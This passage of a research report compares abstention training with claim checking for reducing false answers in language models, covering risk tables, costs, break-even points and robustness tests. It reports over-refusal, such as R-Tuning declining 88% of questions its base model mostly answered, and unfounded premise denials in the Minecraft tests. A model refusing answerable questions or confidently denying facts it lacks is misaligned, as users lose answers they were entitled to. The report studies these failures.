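Token probability was almost useless in that case. The figures imply that the original model got about 40% of all questions wrong, and 44% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, so withholding answers at random would have been nearly as good. This may be because the models reasoned step by step before answering. Once the reasoning has reached an answer, such as 1931, the model will write it with high probability whether or not it is true.

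### Training for accuracy and then setting a threshold

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and use a threshold to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then applying each estimator to the trained model's answers. They compared the result with TruthRL, R-Tuning (training on examples labelled by whether the model answered them correctly) and UCPO (a method that adjusts the reward for abstaining). All the methods used the same starting models and training questions.

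The table shows the average risk over the nine combinations. Each row uses the answer rates of the abstention method named in it.

| Abstention method | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy training with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
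| TruthRL, abstention earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than the original model with a probe, which had no extra training. Two results on PopQA, where UCPO got 61% and 72% of its answers wrong, raise its average risk. Without them, its average risk would still be about six points higher than that of accuracy training with a probe.

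TruthRL is the most serious competitor to accuracy training with a probe, which had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and averaged 1.5 points lower across all 27. The advantage came from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, where accuracy training with a probe had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by five points on average. With the two older models, it had lower risk in only eight of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because each accuracy-trained model was compared with three versions of TruthRL that had similar answer rates. These results suggest a tie on the older models and a clear win for accuracy training with a probe on Qwen3 8B. That win may matter more for current systems, since most of them also reason before answering, but it rests on a single small model.

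Grading errors add some doubt. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded the test answers and agreed with people on 91% of a sample of 300. Nearly all its mistakes were correct answers it rejected, so the true risks are probably lower than those in the table. It made these mistakes about equally often for the original models, the accuracy-trained ones and TruthRL, so the ranking should mostly hold. But the sample had only 100 answers from each group, too few to rule out a bias of one or two points, and the average advantage over TruthRL is no larger than that.

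The evidence that accuracy training itself helps is much stronger. The training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination of model and question set. It also lowered the risk at matched coverage in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same kind of estimator on the original model, by 3.6 points on average.

Accuracy training also often made token probability, self-rating and semantic entropy much worse at ranking Llama's answers. The probe held up better, probably because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model. A developer who trains a model further should therefore check its confidence scores again, even if its accuracy has improved.

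### How much control the operator keeps

Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining had little effect on its answer rate. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should, in theory, make the model answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the answer rates of the three versions were less than five percentage points apart. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the answer rate rose when it should have fallen, from 38% when abstaining earned −0.5 to 46% when it earned +0.5.

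Zhang and colleagues also tried lower rewards for abstaining with Qwen2.5. When an abstention earned −1, the same as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward from there to 0 changed little. This may be partly because, as Che and colleagues describe, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the rewards once a model has become cautious.

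An operator can add a probe to TruthRL, but the probe can only withhold more answers, not recover the ones the model never gave. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3. On TriviaQA, the combination did about as well as accuracy training with a probe. On the other two sets, it was sometimes better at low answer rates and worse near TruthRL's own rate. Abstention training may therefore still help an operator who wants only a few very reliable answers, though the evidence comes from only one model.

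All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones are thought to have. They answered short questions from memory, each with a single name, date or other item as the answer. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, agents and questions with retrieved documents to future work. The method with the best results needs access to the model's hidden state, which commercial providers generally don't offer. A customer of such a provider could still use semantic entropy, but accuracy training combined with it beat TruthRL by only 0.2 points on average, which is effectively a tie.

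### Where claim checking fits in

Zhang and colleagues compared abstention training with thresholds, not with claim checking, so their results allow only an indirect comparison between the two main approaches. For short answers, thresholds are a fairly close substitute for claim checking. An answer such as "1931" contains one claim, so a system that withholds it when a verifier flags it is doing selective answering, with the verifier as the confidence estimator.

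So we can use a verifier's two error rates directly in the formula. Suppose again that a model gets 40 of 100 short questions wrong, and that the verifier has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The verifier withholds 32 wrong answers and three right ones. Of the 65 answers that remain, eight are wrong, which is a risk of 12%.

An abstention-trained model might also answer 65 questions and gain five points from better answers. It would then match this result if about 29 of its 35 refusals (82%) were on questions the original model got wrong. TruthRL's average is slightly higher, at 84%, but it comes from different questions and answer rates, and the verifier's rates here are invented. A developer can repeat this calculation with measured rates before deciding whether abstention training is worth trying.

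Published risks aren't directly comparable. With Llama, the version of TruthRL that scores abstentions as 0 got 34% of its answers wrong on Natural Questions and 11% on TriviaQA, even though it answered a larger share of the TriviaQA questions. If a claim checker in one paper has a lower risk than an abstention-trained model in another, easier questions could explain the whole difference.

A direct test would need the same questions, the same starting model and the same grader for both approaches. It should also include a claim checker applied to an accuracy-trained model. Otherwise abstention training would get credit for better answers that ordinary training could also produce. Both approaches should have access to the same evidence, because if only the checker can search the web, the test mostly measures the value of searching.

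A checker that corrects claims should be evaluated separately from one that only deletes them. Correcting 1931 to 1934 in a short answer improves G_ans, while withholding the answer improves G_dis. A checker with a good source could therefore improve both, which a threshold alone can't do.

The share of questions answered is the wrong measure to match for long answers, because a checker might remove one claim from Varrow's biography and keep 19, while an abstention-trained model might write a shorter biography with different claims. One workable method is to split both texts into claims, adjust the checker until both systems average the same number of claims per question, and compare the share of claims that are false. Questions that the trained model declines entirely would count as zero claims. The researchers would also have to check that neither system reached its total with trivial claims,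 such as that Leeds is a place.

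## What each approach costs

Claim checking costs money for every answer, while nearly all the cost of abstention training comes before the model answers anything. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many answers the system gives before the developer replaces the model.

### A cost formula for claim checking

A basic claim checker calls a language model once to split the answer. For each claim, it then searches for evidence and calls a model again for the verdict. The cost of checking an answer with *n* claims is

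*C* = *s* + *n*(*qe* + *v*)

where *s* is the price of the splitting call, *q* the number of searches per claim, *e* the price of a search and *v* the price of a verdict.

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* (September 2026) lists the mid-priced Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the cheap GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol had the same prices as GPT-6.1 Sol on November 18, according to the price tracker ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Iqbal and colleagues paid $0.001 per web search.

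The typical text lengths in the table come from *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's datasets, the average answer had 20 claims and about 370 tokens, and the list of claims had about 330 tokens. The table also assumes 630 tokens of instructions for splitting an answer into claims, one search per claim, and 500 tokens read and 50 written per verdict.

| | 20-claim biography | One-fact answer |
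|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 21 | 2 |
| Searches | 20 | 1 |
| Tokens read | 11,000 | 1,150 |
| Tokens written | 1,330 | 65 |
| Cost with Sol | $0.055 | $0.0040 |
| Cost with Luna | $0.022 | $0.0011 |
| Waiting time, one step at a time | 66 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Waiting time, all claims at once | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |

The waiting times are based on Rajendhran and colleagues' measurements of VeriScore, which splits each sentence into claims in a separate call. An average answer had 14 sentences and 23 claims, so it needed 60 model calls and searches and took 104 seconds. Searches averaged about 0.9 seconds and model calls about 2.2 seconds. The biography would probably take somewhat longer than the table shows, because its single splitting call generates all 20 claims.

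With Luna, searches make up 92% of the cost of checking the biography. With Sol, the cost depends heavily on how long the verifier reasons. Iqbal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reason at length before giving one-word verdicts, and 3,735 verdicts cost $10.27 without searches. The same number of verdicts from GPT-4o cost $1.70. If Sol wrote 500 tokens per verdict instead of 50, checking the biography would cost about 15 cents. Repeated searches would cost more still. Iqbal and colleagues' searching verifier averaged 1.9 searches per item, which would add nearly two cents to the cost of checking the biography, plus the cost of the extra model calls.

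### What abstention training costs

Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognize unanswerable questions. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written, then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning on an existing set of 50,000 question pairs. Each step used 256 questions with five answers to each, so the model generated 128,000 answers during training. This took about five hours on four A100 chips, or 20 chip-hours.

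Suppose an A100 rents for $2 an hour and the fine-tuning takes another ten hours. The computing then costs $60. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 700 hours, or $1,400.

Labelled questions and staff time will usually cost much more. A team that wants the model to abstain on questions in its own field needs questions with reference answers from that field. It also has to choose the rewards, watch for coverage collapse and probably repeat some failed runs. The calculation below assumes $5,000 for the questions and $10,000 for staff. It also assumes $5,000 for setting up a claim checker, which includes labelling some answers to choose a cut-off.

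A model trained to abstain needs almost no extra computation per answer. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the model's replies got shorter during most of the training, so each one might take slightly less computation.

### The break-even point

If training costs *T* and setting up the claim checker costs *S*, the totals are equal after

*N* = (*T* − *S*)/*C*

answers. Under the assumptions above, *T* is $15,060 and *S* is $5,000, a difference of $10,060. The first row of the table counts only the $60 of computing.

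| Costs included | One-fact answers, Sol | One-fact answers, Luna | Biographies, Sol | Biographies, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 15,000 | 52,000 | 1,100 | 2,800 |
| Computing, labels and staff | 2.5 million | 8.8 million | 180,000 | 460,000 |

Training pays for itself very quickly if only computing costs are counted, but with labels and staff included, only a busy service would break even on short answers. The figures for biographies are less meaningful because they assume that the two approaches work equally well, and the evidence for abstention training comes mostly from short questions. A model that has learned to decline short questions may still put a wrong year in a biography.

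The count also restarts when the developer switches to a new model. With a switch every three months, 2.5 million answers is about 28,000 a day. The next training run should be cheaper, because the team can reuse its questions and reference answers. A claim checker can usually stay in place, although a conformal cut-off needs newly labelled answers from the new model. The checker also works on text from any model, while abstention training requires a model the developer can train.

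Falling model prices make claim checking more competitive with training a model to abstain. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that both models cost at most half as much as their predecessors. If the cost of checking an answer halves, twice as many answers can be checked before checking costs as much as training.

Selective answering can cost more than claim checking or much less, depending on the confidence estimator. A hidden-state probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers. If each contains 300 tokens of reasoning, the ten together cost about three cents with Sol, more than seven times as much as checking a one-fact answer with a web search.

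### Checking everything in one call

Rajendhran and colleagues built VeriFastScore to replace VeriScore's many model calls with one. It searches the web for each sentence of the answer before splitting it into claims, then puts the answer and all the search results in a single prompt. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then lists the claims with a verdict on each.

The average time fell from 104 seconds to 23, which is 4.5 times as fast. The researchers report 6.6 times, perhaps because they averaged the speed-ups of individual answers. Searching by sentence also reduced the number of searches from 23 to 14.

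VeriFastScore is faster than VeriScore but less accurate. It was trained to reproduce VeriScore's output, but it missed 15% of the claims in that output and gave the opposite verdict on another 17.6%. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.80 for whole answers and at 0.94 for the averages of 12 models. VeriFastScore is therefore a reasonable way to rank models, but a poor substitute for VeriScore when deciding which claims to delete.

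Some of the disagreements may come from mistakes by VeriScore. One of the researchers read 401 of VeriFastScore's claims and judged only 8.5% of the verdicts wrong. About three-quarters of those errors were unsupported claims marked as supported, which a filter would let through.

Training VeriFastScore took one to two days on four A100s, or roughly 100 to 200 GPU-hours. That is at least five times the computing time of Liang and colleagues' 100 training steps, but a developer can keep the same checker when the answering model changes.

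A current model might not need this training. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o three examples and asked it to do the whole task in one call, it missed 71% of the claims, but GPT-4o is now an old model. If Sol could do the task well in one call, checking a 12-sentence biography would cost about 2.6 cents instead of 5.5, assuming Sol reads 5,000 tokens and writes 400.

To save more time, the researchers also trained a model to give a score without listing any claims. It was right for 75% of the training answers but only 45% of the test answers, so they gave up on it.

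### Small verifiers

Using entailment models for the verdicts also saves computation. These small models only judge whether one text supports another, and they matched general language models as scorers in Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies.

Chen and colleagues report that DeBERTa, a model with 184 million parameters, needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, a general language model. But their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens are 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for DeBERTa and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b, a factor of only 29. If gpt-oss-20b scored each claim five times and averaged the results, as it did in some of their tests, the factor would be 147, which could explain the larger figure.

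The effect on the total cost depends on the system's other costs. If verdicts were free, checking the biography would cost 54% less with Sol but only 7% less with Luna, because the searches would cost the same.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) avoids searches by checking answers only against a document the user supplies. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters extracts the claims in one pass, without reading the document. A version of DeBERTa with 435 million parameters then compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the document, from single sentences to the whole text. Each claim's score is the strongest support in any piece minus the strongest contradiction in any piece. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole answer.

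This method caught 96% to 100% of the news summaries that were unfaithful to the article, depending on which model extracted the claims, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. When the same DeBERTa model compared each whole summary with the whole article, it caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 17% of its flags were wrong. On dialogue summaries, nearly four out of five of the claim-based method's flags were wrong.

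The method also extracts at most ten claims, so it would leave half of Edith Varrow's 20-claim biography unchecked. Raising the limit would increase the number of comparisons, which can already reach 310 for ten claims. Each comparison takes little compute, but Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure the running time or establish whether a single call to a language model that reads the whole document would be faster.

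### When grouping claims saves money

A system can also save verdicts by checking related claims together. Grouping pays for itself only if it costs less than the verdicts it saves. If *g* is the cost of the grouping call and the system combines *n* claims into *m* groups, it saves money when

*g* < *v*(*n* − *m*)

This assumes that a verdict on a group costs no more than a verdict on a single claim, although groups are longer. When Iqbal and colleagues automatically grouped the claims in 276 medical answers, the number of verdicts fell by 73%, but their total cost fell by only 54%.

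When GPT-5.4 extracted and grouped the claims, those two steps cost $23.63, and the whole process cost 19.1% more than checking each claim separately. The published figures imply that the grouping call added about $13.50 but saved only about $8.60 in verdicts. When the small open model GPT-OSS-20B did both steps instead, they cost $0.20, and the whole process was 34.1% cheaper than separate checks.

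Splitting and grouping the claims cost about three times as much as the verdicts, even though an answer needs only one or two calls for these steps. Gemma 4 31B cost $0.29 and matched the human groupings as closely as the more expensive GPT-5.4 did, although the verifier gained less accuracy from Gemma's groups.

Grouping claims saves few verdicts when answers are short. On two medical datasets with mostly one-sentence texts, extracting claims and then grouping them increased total calls by 14.5% and 27.1%. Writing the groups directly in one call reduced total calls by 20.9% and 17.3%.

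### Costs outside computing

Users lose time looking up answers that were wrongly withheld. The verifier in the earlier example withheld three right answers per 100 short questions. If looking up each one takes ten cents' worth of a user's time, that adds 0.3 cents per question, compared with 0.4 cents for checking the answer with Sol.

Abstention training has a similar cost. With retrieved documents, TruthRL's ternary reward produced 3.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than a reward for right answers only. If each lost right answer costs ten cents, the loss over 2.5 million questions is about $9,250, nearly as much as the assumed difference in set-up costs. The developer has to weigh this loss against the errors that each approach prevents, and preventing an error could be worth far more in medicine than in a quiz.

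The choice of reward can matter more than the price of training. Liang and colleagues' model declined 18.8% of answerable questions before training and 20.4% afterwards. When they removed the penalty for declining such questions, the share rose to 36.2%, although training would cost about the same.

Claim checking also delays the answer. A chatbot normally shows its text as it writes, but if the checker needs the finished text, the chatbot has to hold the answer back so that false claims can be removed before the user sees them. It can instead show the answer immediately and mark the doubtful claims a few seconds later, but the user may already have read them. A model trained to abstain adds no such delay.

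If people review the flags, their time will probably be the largest cost. With the 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate used earlier, a verifier raises 175 flags on 100 biographies like Varrow's. If each flag takes three minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour, the review costs $2.63 per biography, nearly 50 times as much as the automatic check with Sol. Reviewing all 20 claims in a biography by hand would cost $30.

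A verifier that costs more per token can therefore lower the total cost. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much per token as Sol, which would raise the cost of checking a biography from 5.5 cents to about 20. Astra would recover the extra 14 cents per biography if it avoided one false alarm in every ten biographies. At a 5% false alarm rate, Sol would raise nine or ten false alarms over the same ten biographies.

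## What happens when the questions or sources change

Developers tune both kinds of system on one collection of questions, answers and sources, but users then bring different questions and sources. A claim checker's errors can come from its splitter, search, verifier or cut-off. Errors in a model trained to abstain can come from the facts it has stored or from its choice of which questions to decline. The table lists six changes and the parts each is most likely to disrupt.

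| Change | Claim checker | Abstention-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | Cut-off, confidence probe | Choice of what to decline |
| Rarer people or things | Search, which finds fewer sources | Stored facts, choice of what to decline |
| Later date | Search index, verifier's own memory | Stored facts, ability to tell new things from invented ones |
| New task format | Splitter, cut-off | Choice of what to decline |
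| Different sources | Verifier, cut-off | Any habit learned with retrieved documents |
| New answering model | Cut-off, confidence probe | Everything, because the training stays with the old model |

Results can also get worse even when every part works as well as before. The verifier in the earlier examples has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If the share of claims that are false drops from 5% to 1%, the share of its flags that are correct drops from 46% to 14%.

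### A cut-off from another model's answers

Conformal filtering uses labelled answers to set a cut-off that should keep errors within a stated limit. It assumes that new answers resemble the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption in two ways, using the biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions from their other tests.

They first changed the model that wrote the labelled data. Qwen3 4B wrote and scored the test answers. The cut-off came either from 50 of Qwen's own answers or from Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 hand-labelled items, which GPT-4 had written. With GPT-4's data, the share of entirely true answers could fall below the target, mostly at strict limits, and it dropped sharply on mathematics. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced Qwen, the filter often missed its target on all three sets. With the very small SmolLM2 360M, it missed mainly on mathematics and Natural Questions.

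Some entailment models seemed to withstand the change when Qwen wrote the answers, but they did so by deleting many more true claims. The advantage disappeared when Llama wrote them.

The labelling changed along with the model. People had labelled GPT-4's claims, but gpt-5-nano labelled the new ones and was told to mark a claim false if the reference text didn't support it well. Stricter labels could explain part of the shortfall. Chance could also explain some of the smaller misses. When a cut-off is set from 50 well-matched answers with a 10% limit, its true success rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Even so, it isn't safe to reuse an old cut-off with a new model.

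In the second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. They kept a false claim only if the model that wrote it rated it as a mistake it could have made. The success rate fell well below the target on all three sets. In mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%, probably because a wrong number looks much like a right one.

Another 10% of claims being false means two more errors in a biography of 20 claims. If the filter has a 90% chance of removing each, it removes both from only 81% of biographies. A filter that used to leave 95% of biographies free of errors would then do so for about 77% (0.95 × 0.81).

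Adding false claims to the labelled answers as well as the test answers can restore the limit. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were false, 10% in the labelled answers was too few, but 25% brought the success rate back to its target. The filter got no better at separating true claims from false ones. It met the target by becoming stricter, which left many more answers empty, especially in mathematics.

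### Citation checkers on real references

Researchers often test checkers on errors they create deliberately, because real errors take a long time to collect. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. Its generated set has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes, made by changing the title, authors, venue, year or identifier of a real record. Its real-world set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from scholarly manuscripts and preprints. A reference to a real paper counts as fake if an important detail is wrong.

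The detection and false alarm rates below come from the published counts.

| Checker | Detection rate: generated | Detection rate: real | False alarm rate: generated | False alarm rate: real | F1: generated | F1: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% | 0.955 | 0.331 |
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% | 0.734 | 0.313 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% | 0.594 | 0.444 |
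| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 14% | 14% | 0.769 | 0.571 |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% | 0.959 | 0.838 |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the genuine references in the generated set but 1,379 in the real set, where only 21% of its flags were correct. Its F1 fell from 96% to 33%, but about half of that drop came from fakes being rarer in the real set, where they made up 14% of references instead of 41%. F1 falls when fakes are rarer, even if a model's error rates stay the same. Gemini 3 Pro's two error rates hardly changed, yet its F1 fell by 20 percentage points. If 41% of the references in the real set had been fake, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 63% at the same error rates.

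Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fake references are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught the same share of them as of the fakes found in manuscripts. That comparison leaves out genuine references, where most of the problems occurred. GPTZero's false alarm rate was almost three times as high on manuscripts as on the generated set. The generated set took its genuine references from clean bibliographic records, while references in manuscripts have missing fields and odd formatting.

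The general models also did not reliably search when told to, so a different setup might change their results considerably. All of them are well behind today's best models. The system that held up best searches the web and then scholarly databases, but the researchers who built it also built the test.

### Questions newer than the sources

New facts are awkward for both approaches because an item missing from an old source may be invented or just recent. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this with Minecraft, a video game that keeps gaining new features. Their search index held the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 300 questions that couldn't be answered from the index, based on pages created later, and 700 that could, based on the older pages. They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step thinking, for a total of 40 configurations.

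One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the item is newer than the index. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Llama 3.3 70B, working without the index, made up an answer of 8. Qwen3 32B said that the item is not in the game and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last reply a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model had no basis for saying that the item didn't exist.

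The table shows averages over the 40 configurations. The first two columns of figures cover the unanswerable questions, and the last column covers the answerable ones.

| Search | Admitted not knowing | Denied the premise | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 13.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to three rounds of search | 46.4% | 17.5% | 69.3% |

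Even an outdated index helped the models identify questions they couldn't answer, perhaps because the passages covered related items but not the one in question. Letting the models search again undid part of this gain and barely improved their accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after its first search, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Providing ten passages instead of five also lowered the rate of correct abstention, from 56.8% to 51.7% on the 11 models tested both ways.

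Updating the index with a page on copper horse armor would make the question answerable, but the search could still miss the page. The standard search returned the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so it would miss some even with a complete index. New pages can also contain errors, and they change the claim checker's scores, so the old cut-off may no longer be suitable.

Thakur and colleagues tested models on answering questions, not on checking claims, but the same models often serve as verifiers. If a new biography of Edith Varrow comes out after the index's last update, the right verdict on a claim about the book is "insufficient evidence". A verifier that behaves like Qwen3 32B would return "refuted", and the system might then delete a true claim. Telling the verifier today's date and when its index was last updated might reduce such errors. The Minecraft prompts did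 not mention that newer items could exist, and the researchers did not test adding such a warning.

### Whether learned abstention transfers

Results from Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a model can abstain well on one kind of question and poorly on another. In AbstentionBench, which has 20 datasets, models declined to answer nearly every question in a set of known unknowns but almost none of the medical cases that lacked necessary details. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

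The effect of training also varied by type of question. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the versions of Tülu 3 released after each stage of training. Training on examples and then on preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered it again.

The finding that reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while thinking but then gave a definite answer. Letting one of them, s1.1, think for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention.

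The newer Minecraft tests only partly support this. Without search, turning on thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average, and in more than half of the lost abstentions the model denied the question's premise instead. With one search, correct abstention fell by only 0.9 points on average, because an average gain of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models nearly offset an average loss of 11.6 points in the other seven models. The findings on thinking also change if premise denials count as abstentions, so thinking may affect how a model declines to answer as much as whether it declines. Newer models were no better than older ones at abstaining.

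Models trained to abstain did decline unanswerable questions more often. Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained to answer only from the documents it receives. With one search, it correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Missing passages can't explain this, because the search found the right passage for 91% of those questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off and no such extra training, correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. It is a different and presumably much larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training, but it does show that a model can decline about as many unanswerable questions while attempting far more of the answerable ones.

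Trust-Align 7B followed the same pattern, as did Abstain-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to say what information is missing. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training made the models more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

Gao and colleagues got more encouraging results with KARL, a method that rewards abstention only when every answer in a sampled group is wrong. They trained models on Natural Questions and tested them on datasets including biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B.

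| Training | BioASQ: right | BioASQ: wrong | BioASQ: declined | ARC: right | ARC: wrong | ARC: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | 81.7% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| R-Tuning | 27.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% | 10.3% | 1.9% | 87.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 71.9% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
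| KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 9.1% |

R-Tuning, which trains a model on fixed "I don't know" labels, failed badly on the multiple-choice questions. The trained model declined 88% of them, although the original model got 82% right. Of the answers the trained model still gave, 16% were wrong, compared with 18% for the original model, so declining questions at random would have done almost as well. The model had apparently learned to decline questions that looked unfamiliar rather than hard ones.

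KARL did much better. Per 100 biomedical questions, it made 24.5 fewer errors than the model rewarded only for right answers, but also gave 8.3 fewer right answers. It lost more right answers per error avoided on Natural Questions, the dataset it was trained on, where it made 27.0 fewer errors and gave 13.6 fewer right answers.

The result depends on the model, though. With Qwen2.5 7B, KARL avoided 17.5 errors per 100 biomedical questions but lost 17.7 right answers. Random refusals would have lost about 1.5 right answers for each error avoided, so KARL's refusals were only somewhat better than chance. The original Qwen model already declined 22% of these questions, which left less room for improvement over plain prompting.

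Training a model to abstain can also make it decline problems that need no stored facts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, Llama declined 28% after training with the ternary reward, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, it declined 11% and got 62.5% right. None of these tests isolates facts that are newer than the model, so they don't contradict the Minecraft results.

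### Probes that learn the benchmark

A confidence probe, which reads a model's internal state, can score very well in a test and fail in use because of how researchers built the test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 ways of detecting false answers on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the text the model reads contains answers written in advance, including the correct one. A probe can then pick up differences in wording that are unrelated to what the model knows.

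To measure this, the researchers built a control that compares the wording of the false and correct answers without using the model. On HaluEval, a popular dataset of this kind, the control scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96. When they repeated the test with answers the model had written, DRIFT scored 0.62. The second result is more convincing because the control uses the correct answer, which no probe would have in practice.

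Some probes still work on freely written answers. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA, a simpler probe from 2023, both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B. The wording control scored 0.77 there, so wording may account for part of the probes' scores. On RAGTruth, where models answer from documents and experts label the errors, the two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but they also report a score of 0.78 for a method that compares internal states across ten answers. If that figure is correct, the dataset is less difficult than they suggest.

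Probes also transferred poorly between datasets. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on held-out HaluBench answers but between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it tended to rank false and true answers the wrong way round. The HaluBench probe is better evidence of poor transfer, because the RAGTruth probe didn't work on its own dataset either.

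The method that did best in Zhang and colleagues' comparison trains a model for accuracy and then uses a probe to decide what to withhold. They trained the probes on the models' own answers, so answers planted in the prompt can't explain that result. But a developer will probably need to fit a new probe for each new subject. Confidence that the model learns to report in words may transfer better. In Damani and colleagues' tests, it ranked answers to unfamiliar questions better than token probability did.

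### Which approach holds up better

None of these studies put a claim checker and an abstention-trained model through the same change, so most of the comparison is indirect.

When the answering model changes, a claim checker needs only a new cut-off, but abstention training has to start again. This is the clearest case, and it follows from how the two approaches work, so it needs little experimental support.

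For new facts, claim checking with an up-to-date source is better than training a model to abstain, because abstention training cannot supply a fact missing from the model's training data. This is also fairly certain, although an abstaining model that could search the same source would gain much of the benefit. If the source is as old as the model, both approaches depend on a model indicating that it lacks the fact, and the Minecraft results give little reason to rely on that.

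A model that answers from memory has an advantage when the sources change, because it doesn't use them. If an index loses half of its pages, a checker that deletes unsupported claims will start deleting true ones. This advantage is limited, because the model's memory still has all its old errors.

Claim checking probably works better than trained abstention on a new subject if a reliable source covers it. The verifier compares a claim with a text, and that task changes less between botany and medicine than the model's knowledge does. Confidence in this should be low, because Chen and colleagues showed how easily a cut-off fails, and KARL's results with Llama show that learned abstention can transfer well.

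Moving from short answers to long ones favors claim checking, which can remove a wrong year and keep the rest. A checker that does well on clean examples, as GPT-5.2 did on references, can fail on messier input. Questions about obscure people give neither approach a clear advantage, because both the model's knowledge and the search results are more limited.

### A test before release

A team can check most of this in advance by testing the system on several separate sets of questions, with the same model, prompts, index and cut-off it plans to release.

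1. Collect a familiar set that resembles the tuning data, then one set for each change the team expects, such as a new subject, rarer people or longer answers. Use real user questions and real model errors where possible, with false claims about as common as they will be in use.

2. Build a dated set from pages created after both the index and the model's training data end. Add a matching set from older pages, written in the same way, so that the system can't pass by declining everything. Thakur and colleagues dropped any question that contained a word such as "new" or "recently", which would give away the later ones. They also allowed at most ten questions per page.

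3. Run the dated questions twice, first with the old index and then with the new pages added. The system should admit that it doesn't know in the first run and answer correctly in the second. A failure only in the second run points to the search or to how the system uses what it finds. Count premise denials separately from abstentions.

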